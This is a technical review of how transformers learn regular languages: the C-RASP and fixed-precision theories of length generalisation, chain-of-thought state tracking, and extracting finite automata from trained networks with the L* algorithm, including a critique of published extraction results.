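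A single layer is not deep enough to compute the state with a tree. In the first version of *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (2024), Adriaensen and Maene suggest that their one-layer networks generalise well when a bounded number of symbols determines the state. For example, in the language Ones (1\*), a single 0 anywhere means the string is rejected, and in First, only the first symbol matters. In a two-square corridor, the last step determines the position. In a three-square corridor, any two consecutive steps in the same direction do, because they always end at a wall.

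The attention patterns fit this explanation. Heads in the Ones network attended to 0s, and one head in the First network attended almost exclusively to the opening symbol. In the network for the three-square corridor, one head attended to the current symbol and one to each of the two before it. But these patterns come from a single six-symbol string, and Adriaensen and Maene leave causal tests, such as disabling a head, to future work.

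The paper's more persuasive evidence is that the idea predicts errors. Softmax attention is an average, so the influence of any one symbol on a one-layer network shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n on a string of n symbols. A 0 followed by a long run of 1s should eventually cause errors in both the Ones and the First network. It did, starting at positions 54 and 132 respectively, after training on strings of 32 symbols. The network for the three-square corridor is weak on a different string, the alternating 0101…, which never contains two equal steps in a row. It made errors on that string before position 40.

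### Writing the state out

A transformer does not need shortcuts if it can write down each state before computing the next. In this method, called chain-of-thought, the output so far becomes part of the input, so the transformer can compute each new state by applying δ once, to the last state written and the next symbol.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-2-style networks this way on three 60-state machines, including A₅. By swapping activations between inputs, they traced the computation mainly to feed-forward layers. Attention brings the next symbol to the position of the last written state, and the late feed-forward layers produce the new state. Of the 3,600 combinations of state and symbol, 60 lead to any given new state. Many late neurons were active on just the combinations that lead to one particular state.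 This let the researchers assign 90.0% of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer to states, and 79.6% and 38.7% in the two layers before it. Two inputs activated almost the same neurons if they led to the same state, and almost entirely different ones otherwise.

These neurons amount to a transition table. When Zhang, Du and colleagues put a false state into the written trace, accuracy barely changed if the state was an earlier one, but fell to 0.017 if it was the most recent. They treat this as a weakness, but it is also how a one-step machine should behave, since it computes each state from only the previous state and the current symbol. In these three machines, a given symbol never sends two different states to the same next state, so applying the correct rule to a wrong state always gives a wrong result. Training on traces with such errors raised accuracy to 0.896, apparently because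 the network learned to recover the true state from its earlier activations, so it was no longer a pure one-step machine.

Liu and colleagues point out that a network given a written trace of states can still compute the same shortcut without using them, so they also biased attention towards recent positions. Networks trained with both the trace and this bias kept perfect accuracy on Parity when the mix of 0s and 1s changed.

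Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained networks on full traces over 15 to 25 steps, then removed the intermediate states one at a time until the network had to give the final state at once. Networks trained this way often succeeded, sometimes with a single layer, while those trained from the beginning on the final state alone failed. For a fixed number of parameters, extra width helped more than extra depth. The networks had evidently not learned to perform one written step in each layer. Accuracy on inputs with unusual totals also fell as states were removed, which suggests that the networks were moving to a shortcut like counting.

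Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that weaning works in a simplified case, where a one-layer network has to learn the parity of an unknown subset of its input bits and becomes correct on every input. However, the proof gives the network a ready-made function for telling odd from even, which is the part they suspect fails in the experiments.

Direct training failed at 25 steps here, while Liu and colleagues' networks managed 100, probably because Liu and colleagues supplied the state after every symbol as a training label. When they hid a growing share of those labels, accuracy on S₅ dropped. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difficulty with programs that permute variables and only occasionally print them. Transformers fail at this task, while some recurrent networks succeed.

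### One diagram, several computations

Because the smallest DFA is unique, any extraction method that relies on a network's answers and finds the smallest machine must return the same diagram for an associative network and a parity-associative one, as long as both answer correctly. The diagram can therefore be entirely right about behaviour and not show which algorithm produced it. Its arrows correspond directly to parts of the network when the network writes out its states and uses them, as the late neurons in Zhang, Du and colleagues' models do. In a network that counts ones or composes blocks, no component carries out the transition from one state to the next. For a parity-associative network on S₃, a cascade of a two-state counter and a three-state machine would be closer to the computation than the usual six-state diagram.

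The difference matters most where the network fails, because the likely errors depend on the algorithm. A network that counts is likely to fail on rare totals, while one that averages is likely to fail on strings with a single early 0. Adriaensen and Maene's extraction recovered the correct two-state machine from their Ones networks, and the machine's agreement with the networks was 1.000 on random strings of 1,000 symbols. Random strings almost never contain 53 ones in a row, so this test was unlikely to catch the error expected from the attention mechanism.

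## Which regular languages do transformers learn beyond the training length?

An extracted machine describes the learnt language, which matches the target only as far as the network stays correct. If a network trained on Parity is right on every string of up to 50 symbols and rejects everything longer, the smallest DFA for its learnt language must track length as well as parity, so it needs 101 states instead of two. If the network's answers on strings of 51 symbols instead followed no pattern at all, the smallest DFA would have more than 30 trillion states, because nearly every prefix of 45 symbols would need its own state.

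Only a network that stays correct at every length is sure to contain the small machine the experimenter expects. A network that fails on long strings might still have learnt a small machine, but the wrong one. It therefore helps to know which regular languages transformers learn beyond the training length.

### Parity can be expressed but is rarely learnt

Even if some setting of a transformer's weights recognises a language, training on short strings may not find it. The previous section's limit on unsolvable languages concerns whether such a setting exists, and it assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, still listed that as an open problem in August 2026. Anthropic's proof in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, gives no technique for separating ordinary complexity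 classes, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

Parity is solvable, so none of this rules it out. But Li and Cotterell's transformers did little better than guessing on strings longer than those in training, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 100% in every run.

The usual explanation for the difficulty of Parity is its sensitivity. Changing any symbol of a string changes whether its number of ones is odd, so the answer depends on every symbol. In 1\*, by contrast, a string with two 0s is still rejected after any single symbol is changed. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that, in a transformer with softmax attention, changing one symbol in a string of n symbols has an effect on the output that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, so confidence on Parity must fall as strings get longer. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak nevertheless built a transformer by hand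 that classifies every string correctly, though by a shrinking margin, and showed that layer normalisation can restore the margin. In 2024, Hahn and Mark Rofin traced the difficulty to training. They proved that transformers whose output depends on many symbols lie at isolated points in the space of weights, where a small change to the weights stops them working. Training therefore tends towards less sensitive functions that also fit the short strings.

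But sensitivity can't fully explain which languages transformers learn. Whether a string ends in a particular symbol depends on only one position, yet Li and Cotterell's transformers reached at most 64.8% on a language of this kind.

### What fixed precision allows

Li and Cotterell prove their theorem about fixed-precision transformers using a small logic that defines exactly the languages these transformers recognise. Its formulas are built from tests of which symbol is at a position, combined using "and", "not" and one other operator, "at some earlier position". For example, the formula "at some earlier position there is a 1, and at some position before that a 0", evaluated just past the end of a string, is true exactly when the string contains a 0 somewhere before a 1.

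The logic is this weak because fixed precision limits how high an attention head can count. The logic can express such a limited count by nesting conditions. For example, "an earlier position of this kind, with another before it" means that there are at least two such positions.

The converse is harder to prove because a transformer has to detect that a property held earlier even when it held at so many positions that the attention weight on each rounds to zero. Li and Cotterell use two layers. The first checks for the property directly, which works if it held only a few times. It also marks each position where the property holds and attention can still detect an earlier case. Only a limited number of positions can be marked, so the second layer can always detect them. Whenever the property held earlier, at least one of the two layers detects it.

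A language is definable in this logic exactly when its smallest DFA is partially ordered. Li and Cotterell's trained networks learned these languages beyond the training length, but not the others they were tested on. Brackets nested two deep are not definable in this logic, and the best run on them reached 83.4%.

This agreement is a little puzzling because Li and Cotterell used 32-bit numbers, and their strings were short enough for attention to cover every earlier position without underflow. The rounding that the proof depends on therefore can't explain why these networks failed. Other researchers, including Bhattamishra and colleagues, had already trained transformers that did generalise on bounded Dyck languages.

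### Counting as a programming language

C-RASP is a small programming language whose characteristic operation is counting. For a property φ, let #φ be the number of positions up to and including the current one where φ holds. A C-RASP test compares a weighted sum of such counts with a constant:

λ₁·#φ₁ + … + λₖ·#φₖ ≥ C

A property can be "the symbol here is 0", another test, or a combination of these using "and" and "not". The program gives its answer after the last symbol, from counts alone. A program for (01)\* needs two steps:

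- There is an **error** at a position if #0 − #1 ≥ 2 or #1 − #0 ≥ 1.
- **Accept** if #1 − #0 ≥ 0 and there has been no error so far.

On 0110, the two symbols balance at the end, but the program has already recorded an error:

| Symbol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #0 − #1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Error here | no | no | yes | no |
| Errors so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept | no | yes | no | no |

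An attention head can count by weighting all positions equally, as in the one-layer solution for Parity. Counting the errors requires a second layer because the errors depend on counts.

C-RASP can express some non-regular languages, such as "more 0s than 1s". But its tests can't compute a remainder, so it can't express Parity, and they can't find the most recent 1, so it can't express a memory cell either. Liu and colleagues built their shortcuts for solvable machines from counters modulo a prime and memory cells. A shortcut can therefore exist for a language on which C-RASP predicts no generalisation to longer strings.

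Xinting Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealised learner generalises to longer strings on the languages in C-RASP, and experiments suggested that real transformers fail to do so on the others. But there was still no way to tell whether a given regular language is in C-RASP.

### Cascades of counters that can break

Yang and colleagues prove that the regular languages in C-RASP are those that can be built from bounded-depth Dyck languages using wreath products and basic operations such as "and", "or" and "not". A wreath product is a cascade of machines, as in Krohn and Rhodes's theorem. The machine for a bounded Dyck language is a counter that breaks permanently if the count leaves a fixed range. So a regular language is in C-RASP exactly when cascades of these breakable counters can recognise it.

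Their decision procedure works on the language's syntactic monoid, the set of distinct state-to-state functions that blocks of symbols produce in the smallest DFA, together with the rule for composing them. For (01)\*, these are the six functions described in the previous section. The procedure searches for integer counters whose totals stay bounded as long as the machine can still undo what it has just read, and adds them to the cascade one at a time. The language is in C-RASP if the counters eventually make every necessary distinction, and is not if the procedure runs out of informative bounded counters before then. Counters with unbounded totals don't help because a threshold test cannot distinguish between very large totals.

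The running time is polynomial in the size of the monoid, which can be much larger than the DFA, since n states allow up to nⁿ functions.

Every regular language in C-RASP also passes a simpler check, although some languages outside C-RASP pass it too. The language must be star-free, which rules out counting modulo a number, and its monoid must not contain a memory cell. Call a block of symbols stable if reading it twice has the same effect as reading it once. Two stable blocks with different effects form a memory cell if appending symbols to either one can produce the effect of the other.

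In (01)\*, the blocks 01 and 10 are both stable. But 01 sends the state half to dead, which nothing appended can undo, while 10 sends half back to half, so the blocks do not form a memory cell and the language passes the check. In Tomita 4 (no three 0s in a row), the blocks 1 and 10 are both stable. Appending 0 to 1 gives 10, and appending 1 to 10 gives 101, which has the same effect as 1, so the blocks form a memory cell and the language fails. The corridors fail too, because a long enough run of steps in either direction overwrites the walker's position.

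| Languages | Partially ordered DFA | In C-RASP |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1, Tomita 7, First | yes | yes |
| (01)\*, Tomita 2, D₂ and deeper | no | yes |
| Tomita 4, corridors of two or more squares | no | no |
| Parity, Tomita 3, 5 and 6 | no | no |

The fixed-precision theorem and C-RASP give different predictions only for the second row.

### Two languages that look alike

Yang and colleagues open with (ab+bbaa)\* and (ab+aabb)\*. Both are star-free and neither has a partially ordered DFA, so they fall into the same class under the older classifications. Only (ab+bbaa)\* is in C-RASP. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, transformers generalised to longer strings for (ab+bbaa)\* but not for (ab+aabb)\*.

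In (ab+aabb)\*, the running total of a's minus b's is 1 in two situations: after the first a of a block, when either symbol may follow, and after aab, when only b may. From both situations, reading ba leads to the first and reading baab leads to the second. The two strings therefore act like writes to a memory cell, and the network has to work out which came last. Counting the visits to each total isn't enough, because any number of ab blocks can separate one aabb from the next.

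In (ab+bbaa)\*, the total is also −1 in two situations, after the first b of a bbaa block and after bba. Here a bounded count can separate them. The count is the number of times a b has brought the total to −1, minus the number of times a b has brought it to −2. It is 1 after the first b of a bbaa block and 0 after bba. The ab blocks don't change the count because they only move the total between 0 and 1.

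### The test on 125 languages

To test whether the theory predicts what training produces, Yang and colleagues assembled 125 regular languages, 100 of them from randomly generated regular expressions. For each language, they trained GPT-2-style networks on a sample of 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols to predict the state of the language's DFA after every prefix. They then tested the networks on strings of up to 500 symbols, with 1,000 strings in each range of 50 lengths.

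They removed the positional encodings, leaving the causal mask as the only source of order. They also put a separator between symbols and asked for the state only at the separators, so the network had to retrieve the latest symbol through attention. Without separators, it would have that symbol directly available when giving its answer, and in (ab)\* the latest symbol alone reveals the state of any valid non-empty prefix. Yang and colleagues argue that real state tracking should still work when symbols that do nothing are inserted.

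On languages in C-RASP, accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond 50 symbols. On the others it collapsed, typically soon after the training length.

These results come from the best runs. For each language, the researchers tried 54 combinations of network size and learning rate, and larger networks if none was perfect on short strings. From the combinations that were perfect, they chose the one that did best on the longest test strings. They then retrained it from up to 1,000 random starting points, stopping once five runs were perfect on short strings, and plotted the best of the five. The failures are convincing because even settings chosen for their performance on long strings didn't generalise. The successes are weaker evidence because they show what a transformer can learn, not what it usually learns.

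The averages over the five runs show the same division, with high accuracy inside C-RASP and consistent failure outside it. But they depend on the chosen settings and leave out every run that was imperfect on short strings. The pattern also held with ten times as much data, and on 50 more complex languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols. However, the 125 languages include near-duplicates such as (aa)\*, (cc)\*, (aa+aa)\* and (bb)\*(bb)\*, which differ only in the letter they use.

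The conflict with Li and Cotterell, whose transformers never became perfect on (01)\*, remains to be explained. Yang and colleagues point out that Li and Cotterell tested only three languages that are in C-RASP but not partially ordered. The training tasks also differed. Li and Cotterell's networks learned to classify whole strings as inside or outside the language, while Yang and colleagues' networks received the correct state after every prefix, which is much more information. The difference in tasks is a plausible explanation, but neither experiment changed only the task.

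Most transformers in use have positional information, which changes the class of languages. According to Yang and colleagues, the version of C-RASP for learned position vectors adds periodic and local operations, which let a program test a position's remainder modulo a fixed number and look back a fixed distance. These operations make (00)\* and Tomita 4 expressible. There is no decision procedure for this larger class yet.

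### How long the training strings must be

An experimenter who knows that a language is in C-RASP still doesn't know how long the training strings need to be. For fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings, Henry and colleagues prove that if two networks agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all strings. The proof combines the two networks into one partially ordered machine, which enters a "disagree" state as soon as their outputs differ. If a long string leads to that state, deleting every symbol that left the machine's state unchanged gives a string that still leads there. The length of this string is at most the number of steps in the machine's longest chain of states.

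At 32-bit precision, the bound on that length is far too large to use. In practice, lengthening the training strings can help more than adding new ones. In one task, the network has to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have occurred. No string of fewer than 15 letters contains them all, and only about three in a million random strings of exactly 15 letters do. On average, it takes about 50 random letters to see every one. Henry and colleagues tested trained networks on strings five times as long as the training strings and found that networks trained on longer strings often needed many fewer examples.

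C-RASP in general has no comparable guarantee. Henry and colleagues cite a proof that the necessary length can grow faster than any computable function of the model's complexity. So no general formula can compute, from a network's size, a test length that would settle whether it has learnt its target.

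## How does the L* algorithm extract a machine from a transformer?

L* learns a DFA by querying a "teacher" about a language, without examining how the teacher computes its answers. Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, designed it for any teacher that can answer two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed DFA is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must return a counterexample, a string that the DFA misclassifies. In extraction, the trained network serves as the teacher.

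L* can choose which strings to have labelled, which makes the task much easier. Finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard in general, as Adriaensen and Maene note, but L* runs in time polynomial in the size of the smallest DFA, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

### The observation table

L* keeps the answers to its membership queries in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation. The cell in row u and column w records whether uw is in the language. Equivalent prefixes have identical rows, whatever the columns are. If two rows differ in some column, that column's continuation proves that the prefixes are not equivalent. The rows therefore approximate the classes of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, and adding columns improves the approximation. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes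 L* as constructing this equivalence relation step by step.

The upper part of the table contains the prefixes that L* uses as states. The lower part contains each of those prefixes extended by one symbol, and it supplies the transitions. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) calls the lower part the frontier. At the start, the upper part has only one row and the table has only one column, both labeled ε.

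Before L* can build a machine, the table must meet two conditions:

- **Closed:** every row in the frontier also appears in the upper part. Otherwise some transition would lead to a state that doesn't exist yet. L* fixes this by moving the prefix into the upper part and adding its extensions to the frontier.
- **Consistent:** if two upper prefixes have the same row, their extensions by any one symbol also have the same row. Otherwise one state would have two different transitions on the same symbol. If u and v have the same row but ua and va differ in column w, L* adds the column aw, which separates u from v.

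The machine then has one state for each distinct row in the upper part. The start state is the row of ε. Reading the symbol a in the row of u leads to the row of ua. A state accepts if its entry in column ε is "yes".

### Learning (01)\* by hand

L* first asks about ε, 0 and 1. Only ε is in the language, so the frontier row for 0 is "no", which doesn't appear in the upper part. L* moves 0 up and asks about 00 and 01:

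| Part | Prefix | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | yes |
| Upper | 0 | no |
| Frontier | 1 | no |
| Frontier | 00 | no |
| Frontier | 01 | yes |

This table is closed and consistent, so it gives a machine with two states. From the accepting state, both symbols lead to the rejecting state. From the rejecting state, a 0 keeps the machine there and a 1 returns it to the accepting state. The machine accepts every string in (01)\*, but it wrongly accepts 11, because 0 and 1 have the same entry in the table's only column.

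Suppose the teacher returns 11 as a counterexample. L* adds 11 and its prefix 1 to the upper part. The prefixes 0 and 1 now have the same row, but their extensions 01 and 11 do not, so the table is inconsistent. L* adds the column 1:

| Part | Prefix | ε | 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | yes | no | start |
| Upper | 0 | no | yes | half |
| Upper | 1 | no | no | dead |
| Upper | 11 | no | no | dead |
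| Frontier | 00 | no | no | dead |
| Frontier | 01 | yes | no | start |
| Frontier | 10 | no | no | dead |
| Frontier | 110 | no | no | dead |
| Frontier | 111 | no | no | dead |

The three distinct rows give the correct machine. The whole process took two equivalence queries and membership queries on 14 different strings. Weiss and colleagues describe a variant that immediately adds a suffix of the counterexample as a column. Here that suffix is again 1, and the variant needs only 11 strings.

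Any two states in a hypothesis have different rows, so some column proves they are inequivalent. A hypothesis therefore never has more states than the smallest DFA for the language. Each counterexample forces at least one new state, so a language whose smallest DFA has n states needs at most n equivalence queries. If the language isn't regular, L* never finishes.

### Cheap questions and hard ones

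One answers a membership query by running the network on the string and reading the label. An equivalence query is much harder to answer because it concerns infinitely many strings.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study the simpler question of whether a transformer encoder accepts any string at all. This is an equivalence query about the one-state DFA that rejects every string, so equivalence queries in general are at least as hard. They prove that no algorithm can answer it for every encoder in a class whose members put all their attention on the top-scoring positions and have sufficiently expressive position vectors. If every number has a fixed number of bits, an algorithm exists, but none is efficient in the worst case. Limiting string length also makes the question answerable, though it remains NP-complete even when the limit is written in unary,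 as a row of tally marks. These worst-case results don't show that a particular one-layer network is hard to check, but they rule out an efficient exact method that works for all transformers.

One substitute for an equivalence query is random testing. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1987) compares equivalence queries with learning from random samples. The chance that 1,000 random strings miss every disagreement between the DFA and the network is about 0.00004 if the two disagree on 1% of strings, and 0.999 if they disagree on one string in a million.

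Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven Tomita grammars from recurrent networks by testing up to 1,000 random strings per equivalence query. Random testing did badly on balanced brackets mixed with the 26 letters of the alphabet, because random strings almost never contain correctly nested brackets. After 400 seconds, the extracted machines handled nesting only two deep for one network and three deep for another.

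Stronger guarantees require many samples. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a test of whether two probabilistic languages are the same, with a proven bound on the number of samples. But the bound grows with the number of possible strings up to a chosen length, and there are about 8.6 billion binary strings of up to 32 symbols.

### Searching the space of vectors

Weiss and colleagues use the network's internal vectors to guide the search for counterexamples. They divide the space of vectors into regions and treat each region as a state of a second, rough machine. One sample vector per region determines that region's label and transitions, as in Omlin and Giles's method.

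The search explores the rough machine and the L* hypothesis in parallel, breadth-first, and records which hypothesis state goes with each region. When it comes back to a region that it has already expanded, it goes no further along that branch. Two kinds of conflict can interrupt it:

- **The labels differ.** The network accepts a prefix that the hypothesis rejects, or the reverse. That prefix is a counterexample, and the search returns it to L*.
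- **One region goes with two hypothesis states.** The hypothesis has no redundant states, so some continuation w distinguishes the two. The search appends w to the prefixes that led to the region and runs the network on the resulting strings. If the hypothesis is wrong about any of them, that string is a counterexample. If it is right about all of them, the network does treat the prefixes differently, so the region is too coarse and the search splits it.

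To split a region, Weiss and colleagues fit a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two groups of points as far from both as possible. Their boundaries are curved, while Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud use flat ones, called hyperplanes. Each split adds one region, and a decision tree stores the splits. The search then restarts, and if it finishes without a conflict, it accepts the hypothesis.

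Every counterexample is genuine because the search checks it against the network. But as Weiss and colleagues point out, accepting a hypothesis doesn't prove that it matches the network.

The wrong two-state machine for (01)\* shows how the search can fail. At first, all vectors are in one region. The prefixes ε and 0 reach different hypothesis states, and the network also accepts ε and rejects 0, so the search splits the region. Suppose the vector for 1 falls in the same new region as the vector for 0. The hypothesis sends 0 and 1 to the same state, so there is no conflict. The search has already expanded this region from 0, so it never extends 1. If 00 and 01 also land in the expected regions, the search ends without running the network on 11 and accepts the wrong machine.

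Weiss and colleagues guard against this by making the first split much finer. They cut the space along the ten coordinates where the conflicting vectors differ most, which gives up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions. They also supply a few extra strings as possible counterexamples. In one set of ten experiments, they trained recurrent networks to perfect accuracy on random languages whose smallest DFAs had five states. With both precautions, the extracted machines had five states on average and agreed with the networks on every test string, including strings of 1,000 symbols. Without them, the machines had two states on average and agreed with the networks on about two-thirds of the strings.

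On the bracket language, the guided search did far better than random testing. Its machines reached a nesting depth of eight for both networks within the same 400 seconds, mostly because each counterexample was a short string nested one level deeper than the last. For one network, the search then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, even though the network had labelled all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

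### From recurrent networks to transformers

The method needs a label for each string and a vector for each prefix, and a transformer can supply both. Adriaensen and Maene take the prefix vector from just before the unembedding and leave the rest of the search unchanged.

"Extracting Finite-State Machines from Transformers" also extends L* to Moore machines, using a special case of an existing algorithm for machines with several outputs. Table cells now contain labels from any finite set instead of "yes" and "no", and column ε gives each state's label. Closedness and consistency work as before. The same program can then handle membership, state or next-symbol labels.

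With state labels, L* has much less to do. On (01)\*, column ε alone distinguishes start, half and dead:

| Part | Prefix | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | start |
| Upper | 0 | half |
| Upper | 1 | dead |
| Frontier | 00 | dead |
| Frontier | 01 | start |
| Frontier | 10 | dead |
| Frontier | 11 | dead |

The first hypothesis is already correct, and L* has asked about only seven strings, none longer than two symbols.

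A transformer, however, has no one-step update for the prefix vector, so the search has to run the network on the whole string ua to get the vector for ua. This takes more time. More importantly, without a one-step update, the reason for stopping at a region the search has already expanded no longer holds.

Omlin and Giles assumed that small changes in a recurrent network's vector lead to small changes in the next vector. If that holds, two prefixes with similar vectors should behave similarly for at least a few more symbols, and a single sample can reasonably represent its region. In a transformer, similar final vectors are no evidence that the prefixes will behave alike when more symbols follow, so the search may abandon a branch that contains errors.

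Splitting can also fail. A transformer trained on membership may give 0 and 00 the same final vector, since it should reject both. But 01 and 001 have different labels, so the search must separate 0 from 00, which no classifier can do if their vectors are identical.

### The experiment on seven languages

Adriaensen and Maene trained three of their small one-layer networks on each of seven languages, using state labels. For each language, they used 10,000 strings of 32 symbols for training and 1,000 strings of 100 symbols for testing. The validation strings also had 100 symbols, and training stopped when the validation loss stopped improving, so long strings had some influence on which network they kept.

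They generated the strings by random walks through the target machine, favouring states that earlier walks had visited less often. For the extraction, they used the same ten-coordinate first split as Weiss and colleagues and supplied all strings of three symbols as starting examples. After 30 seconds, the program stopped and returned its latest hypothesis.

Accuracy is measured on the last ten positions of each test string. The average correct length is the average number of positions before the first mistake. Its maximum is 101 because the start marker also gets an output. The two "machine" columns measure how well the extracted machine predicts the network's answers, even where those answers are wrong.

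| Language | Exact target | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: machine | Correct length: network | Correct length: machine | Extraction time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 of 3 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 59.292 | 59.667 | 0.15, timeout, 0.19 |
| Ones | 3 of 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 101.000 | 101.000 | 0.10, 0.11, 0.13 |
| G₂ | 3 of 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 101.000 | 101.000 | 0.16, 0.15, 0.16 |
| G₃ | 3 of 3 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 77.125 | 77.125 | 0.21, 0.17, 0.20 |
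| D₁ = (01)\* | 3 of 3 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 88.125 | 88.125 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.19 |
| D₂ | 3 of 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 44.958 | 44.958 | 0.22, 0.23, 0.30 |
| Parity | 2 of 3 | 0.458 | 0.496 | 17.083 | 17.917 | 0.24, 0.12, timeout |

Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method extracts the correct machine whenever the transformer has learnt the language. The results for Ones and G₂ support this, since those networks made no mistakes and every extraction returned the target machine. Adriaensen and Maene later used the method to study a common measure of accuracy and training on positive examples only.

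### Correct machines from incorrect networks

Extracting a correct machine does not prove that the transformer has learnt the language. All three extractions for D₂ returned the exact target, but the networks' average correct length was only about 45. At least two of the three networks must have made mistakes on the test strings, because two perfect networks would have brought the average above 67. For those networks, the extracted machine describes the target language rather than the language the network learnt.

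Parity is a more extreme case. All three networks made mistakes early, and they did no better than guessing on the last ten positions. The method still returned the correct two-state machine in two of the three runs, taking a quarter of a second or less. For every language except Ones and G₂, the same arithmetic as for D₂ implies that the method extracted the exact target from at least one network that made mistakes.

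Readers can't detect this problem from the "machine" columns alone. If the extracted machine is the target, comparing either one with the network gives the same figures. The figures differ only for First and Parity, where one run timed out. On Parity, the large machine from that run agreed with its network on final positions about 11 percentage points more often than the target did.

The accuracy of 1.000 on D₂ is also less impressive than it seems. Under the rule that generated the strings, roughly 99 in 100 should reach the dead state before the last ten positions, so the accuracy mostly measures whether the network recognises strings that became invalid long before they ended.

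The averages may also rest on very few strings. Allowing for rounding, every average correct length in the table is a multiple of 1/24, and every accuracy is a multiple of 1/240. Eight test strings per run would always give such figures, but 1,000 would almost never give them throughout the table. The program may have kept only its last batch, since 1,000 strings in batches of 32 leave a final batch of eight. If so, the exact averages are unreliable, but the mistakes are still real.

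The search misses these mistakes because it tests mainly short strings. For all seven languages, state labels make the first hypothesis correct as long as the network is right on strings of up to three symbols. Only the equivalence query can then find the network's mistakes on longer strings. After the first split there are at most 1,024 regions, and the search expands each one once, by appending each of the two symbols. Unless it makes further splits, it runs the network on at most 2,049 prefixes, about as many as there are binary strings of up to ten symbols. It can follow some branches further, but only while each new prefix reaches a new region.

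In a one-layer transformer, the search is likely to stop reaching new regions early. As a string gets longer, each symbol has less influence on the attention average, so the vectors along a repetitive string such as 010101… tend to settle. The search abandons the branch once they stay in regions it has already expanded, possibly long before the position where the network first makes a mistake. Adriaensen and Maene acknowledge this limit, saying they expect to recover the target if the network is correct beyond the length that the search checks.

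Testing long strings before accepting a hypothesis could have given L* counterexamples for D₂ and Parity, since the test set already contained some. But L* treats every answer as exactly right, so it would then try to build a machine that reproduces the network's mistakes. In their own experiments, Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often made the hypothesis much larger without making it generalise well, and they chose to return the shortest one available.

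Weiss and colleagues' results on imperfectly trained recurrent networks suggest what a more thorough search would produce. In one set of experiments, the target machines had ten states and an alphabet of ten symbols, and the networks were right on 74% of test strings. After 50 seconds, the extracted machines had an average of 116 states and agreed with the networks on about 85% of strings. After 1,000 seconds, they had 810 states and agreed on about 90%.

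## Does extraction need a recurrent copy of the transformer?

The counterexample search that Weiss and colleagues designed relies on a network that updates a single vector as it reads each symbol, which a transformer doesn't do. In one of the first attempts at extraction from transformers, Zhang, Wei and Sun trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extracted the DFA from that network. Adriaensen and Maene, working at the same time, extracted machines without a recurrent copy, so a copy isn't strictly necessary. It does fix a weakness of the direct search, but the DFA then comes from a second network rather than directly from the transformer.

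### The two-step method

Zhang and colleagues treat a BERT-style classifier as a deterministic automaton with continuous states. Like a DFA, it has a start state and an output rule, but its states are vectors of real numbers, so their number has no fixed limit. The state after a prefix is the last-layer vector of the [CLS] token.

Step one trains a recurrent network to imitate this automaton. Step two runs Weiss and colleagues' method on the recurrent network, without using the transformer. L\* queries the recurrent network, whose hidden vectors guide the search for counterexamples.

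Using a recurrent copy of the transformer makes it reasonable to stop the search at a region it has already expanded, because prefixes with similar vectors in a recurrent network usually behave alike for at least a few more symbols. This is not usually true in a transformer.

### What position does to the state

Apart from the missing update, Zhang and colleagues' reason for the copy is that positional embeddings make a symbol's effect depend on where it stands. The transformer is still a deterministic function of the prefix. What may fail is a narrower condition. Write h(u) for the vector that the transformer computes for the prefix u. A one-step update f, with h(ua) = f(h(u), a), exists exactly when

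h(u) = h(v) implies h(ua) = h(va) for every symbol a.

Equal states must lead to equal next states. This condition is easy to meet because position makes prefixes unlikely to share a vector, and if none do, a large enough lookup table can serve as f. But a recurrent network can't learn an arbitrary table from examples, so in practice similar vectors must lead to similar next vectors.

Ordinary training doesn't push a transformer to summarise the past in its latest vector, because attention can look up any earlier symbol when it is needed, as Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They prove that a final vector must contain everything relevant to the future if it gives the right next-symbol probabilities and, together with the next symbol, predicts the next vector. Training on next-symbol prediction alone guarantees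 only the first of these.

A state can include position, so position isn't necessarily an obstacle to extraction. For (00)\*, the state is whether the position is odd or even. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave transformers a position signal that alternates between +1 and −1, and the networks got every test string of (00)\* right, including strings longer than any in training. The same signal failed completely on (0000)\*, which needs a period of four. When networks learned their own position vectors for (00)\*, the vectors looked much like the alternating signal. These networks were right on every string up to the training length and on none beyond it, where they had no trained position vectors.

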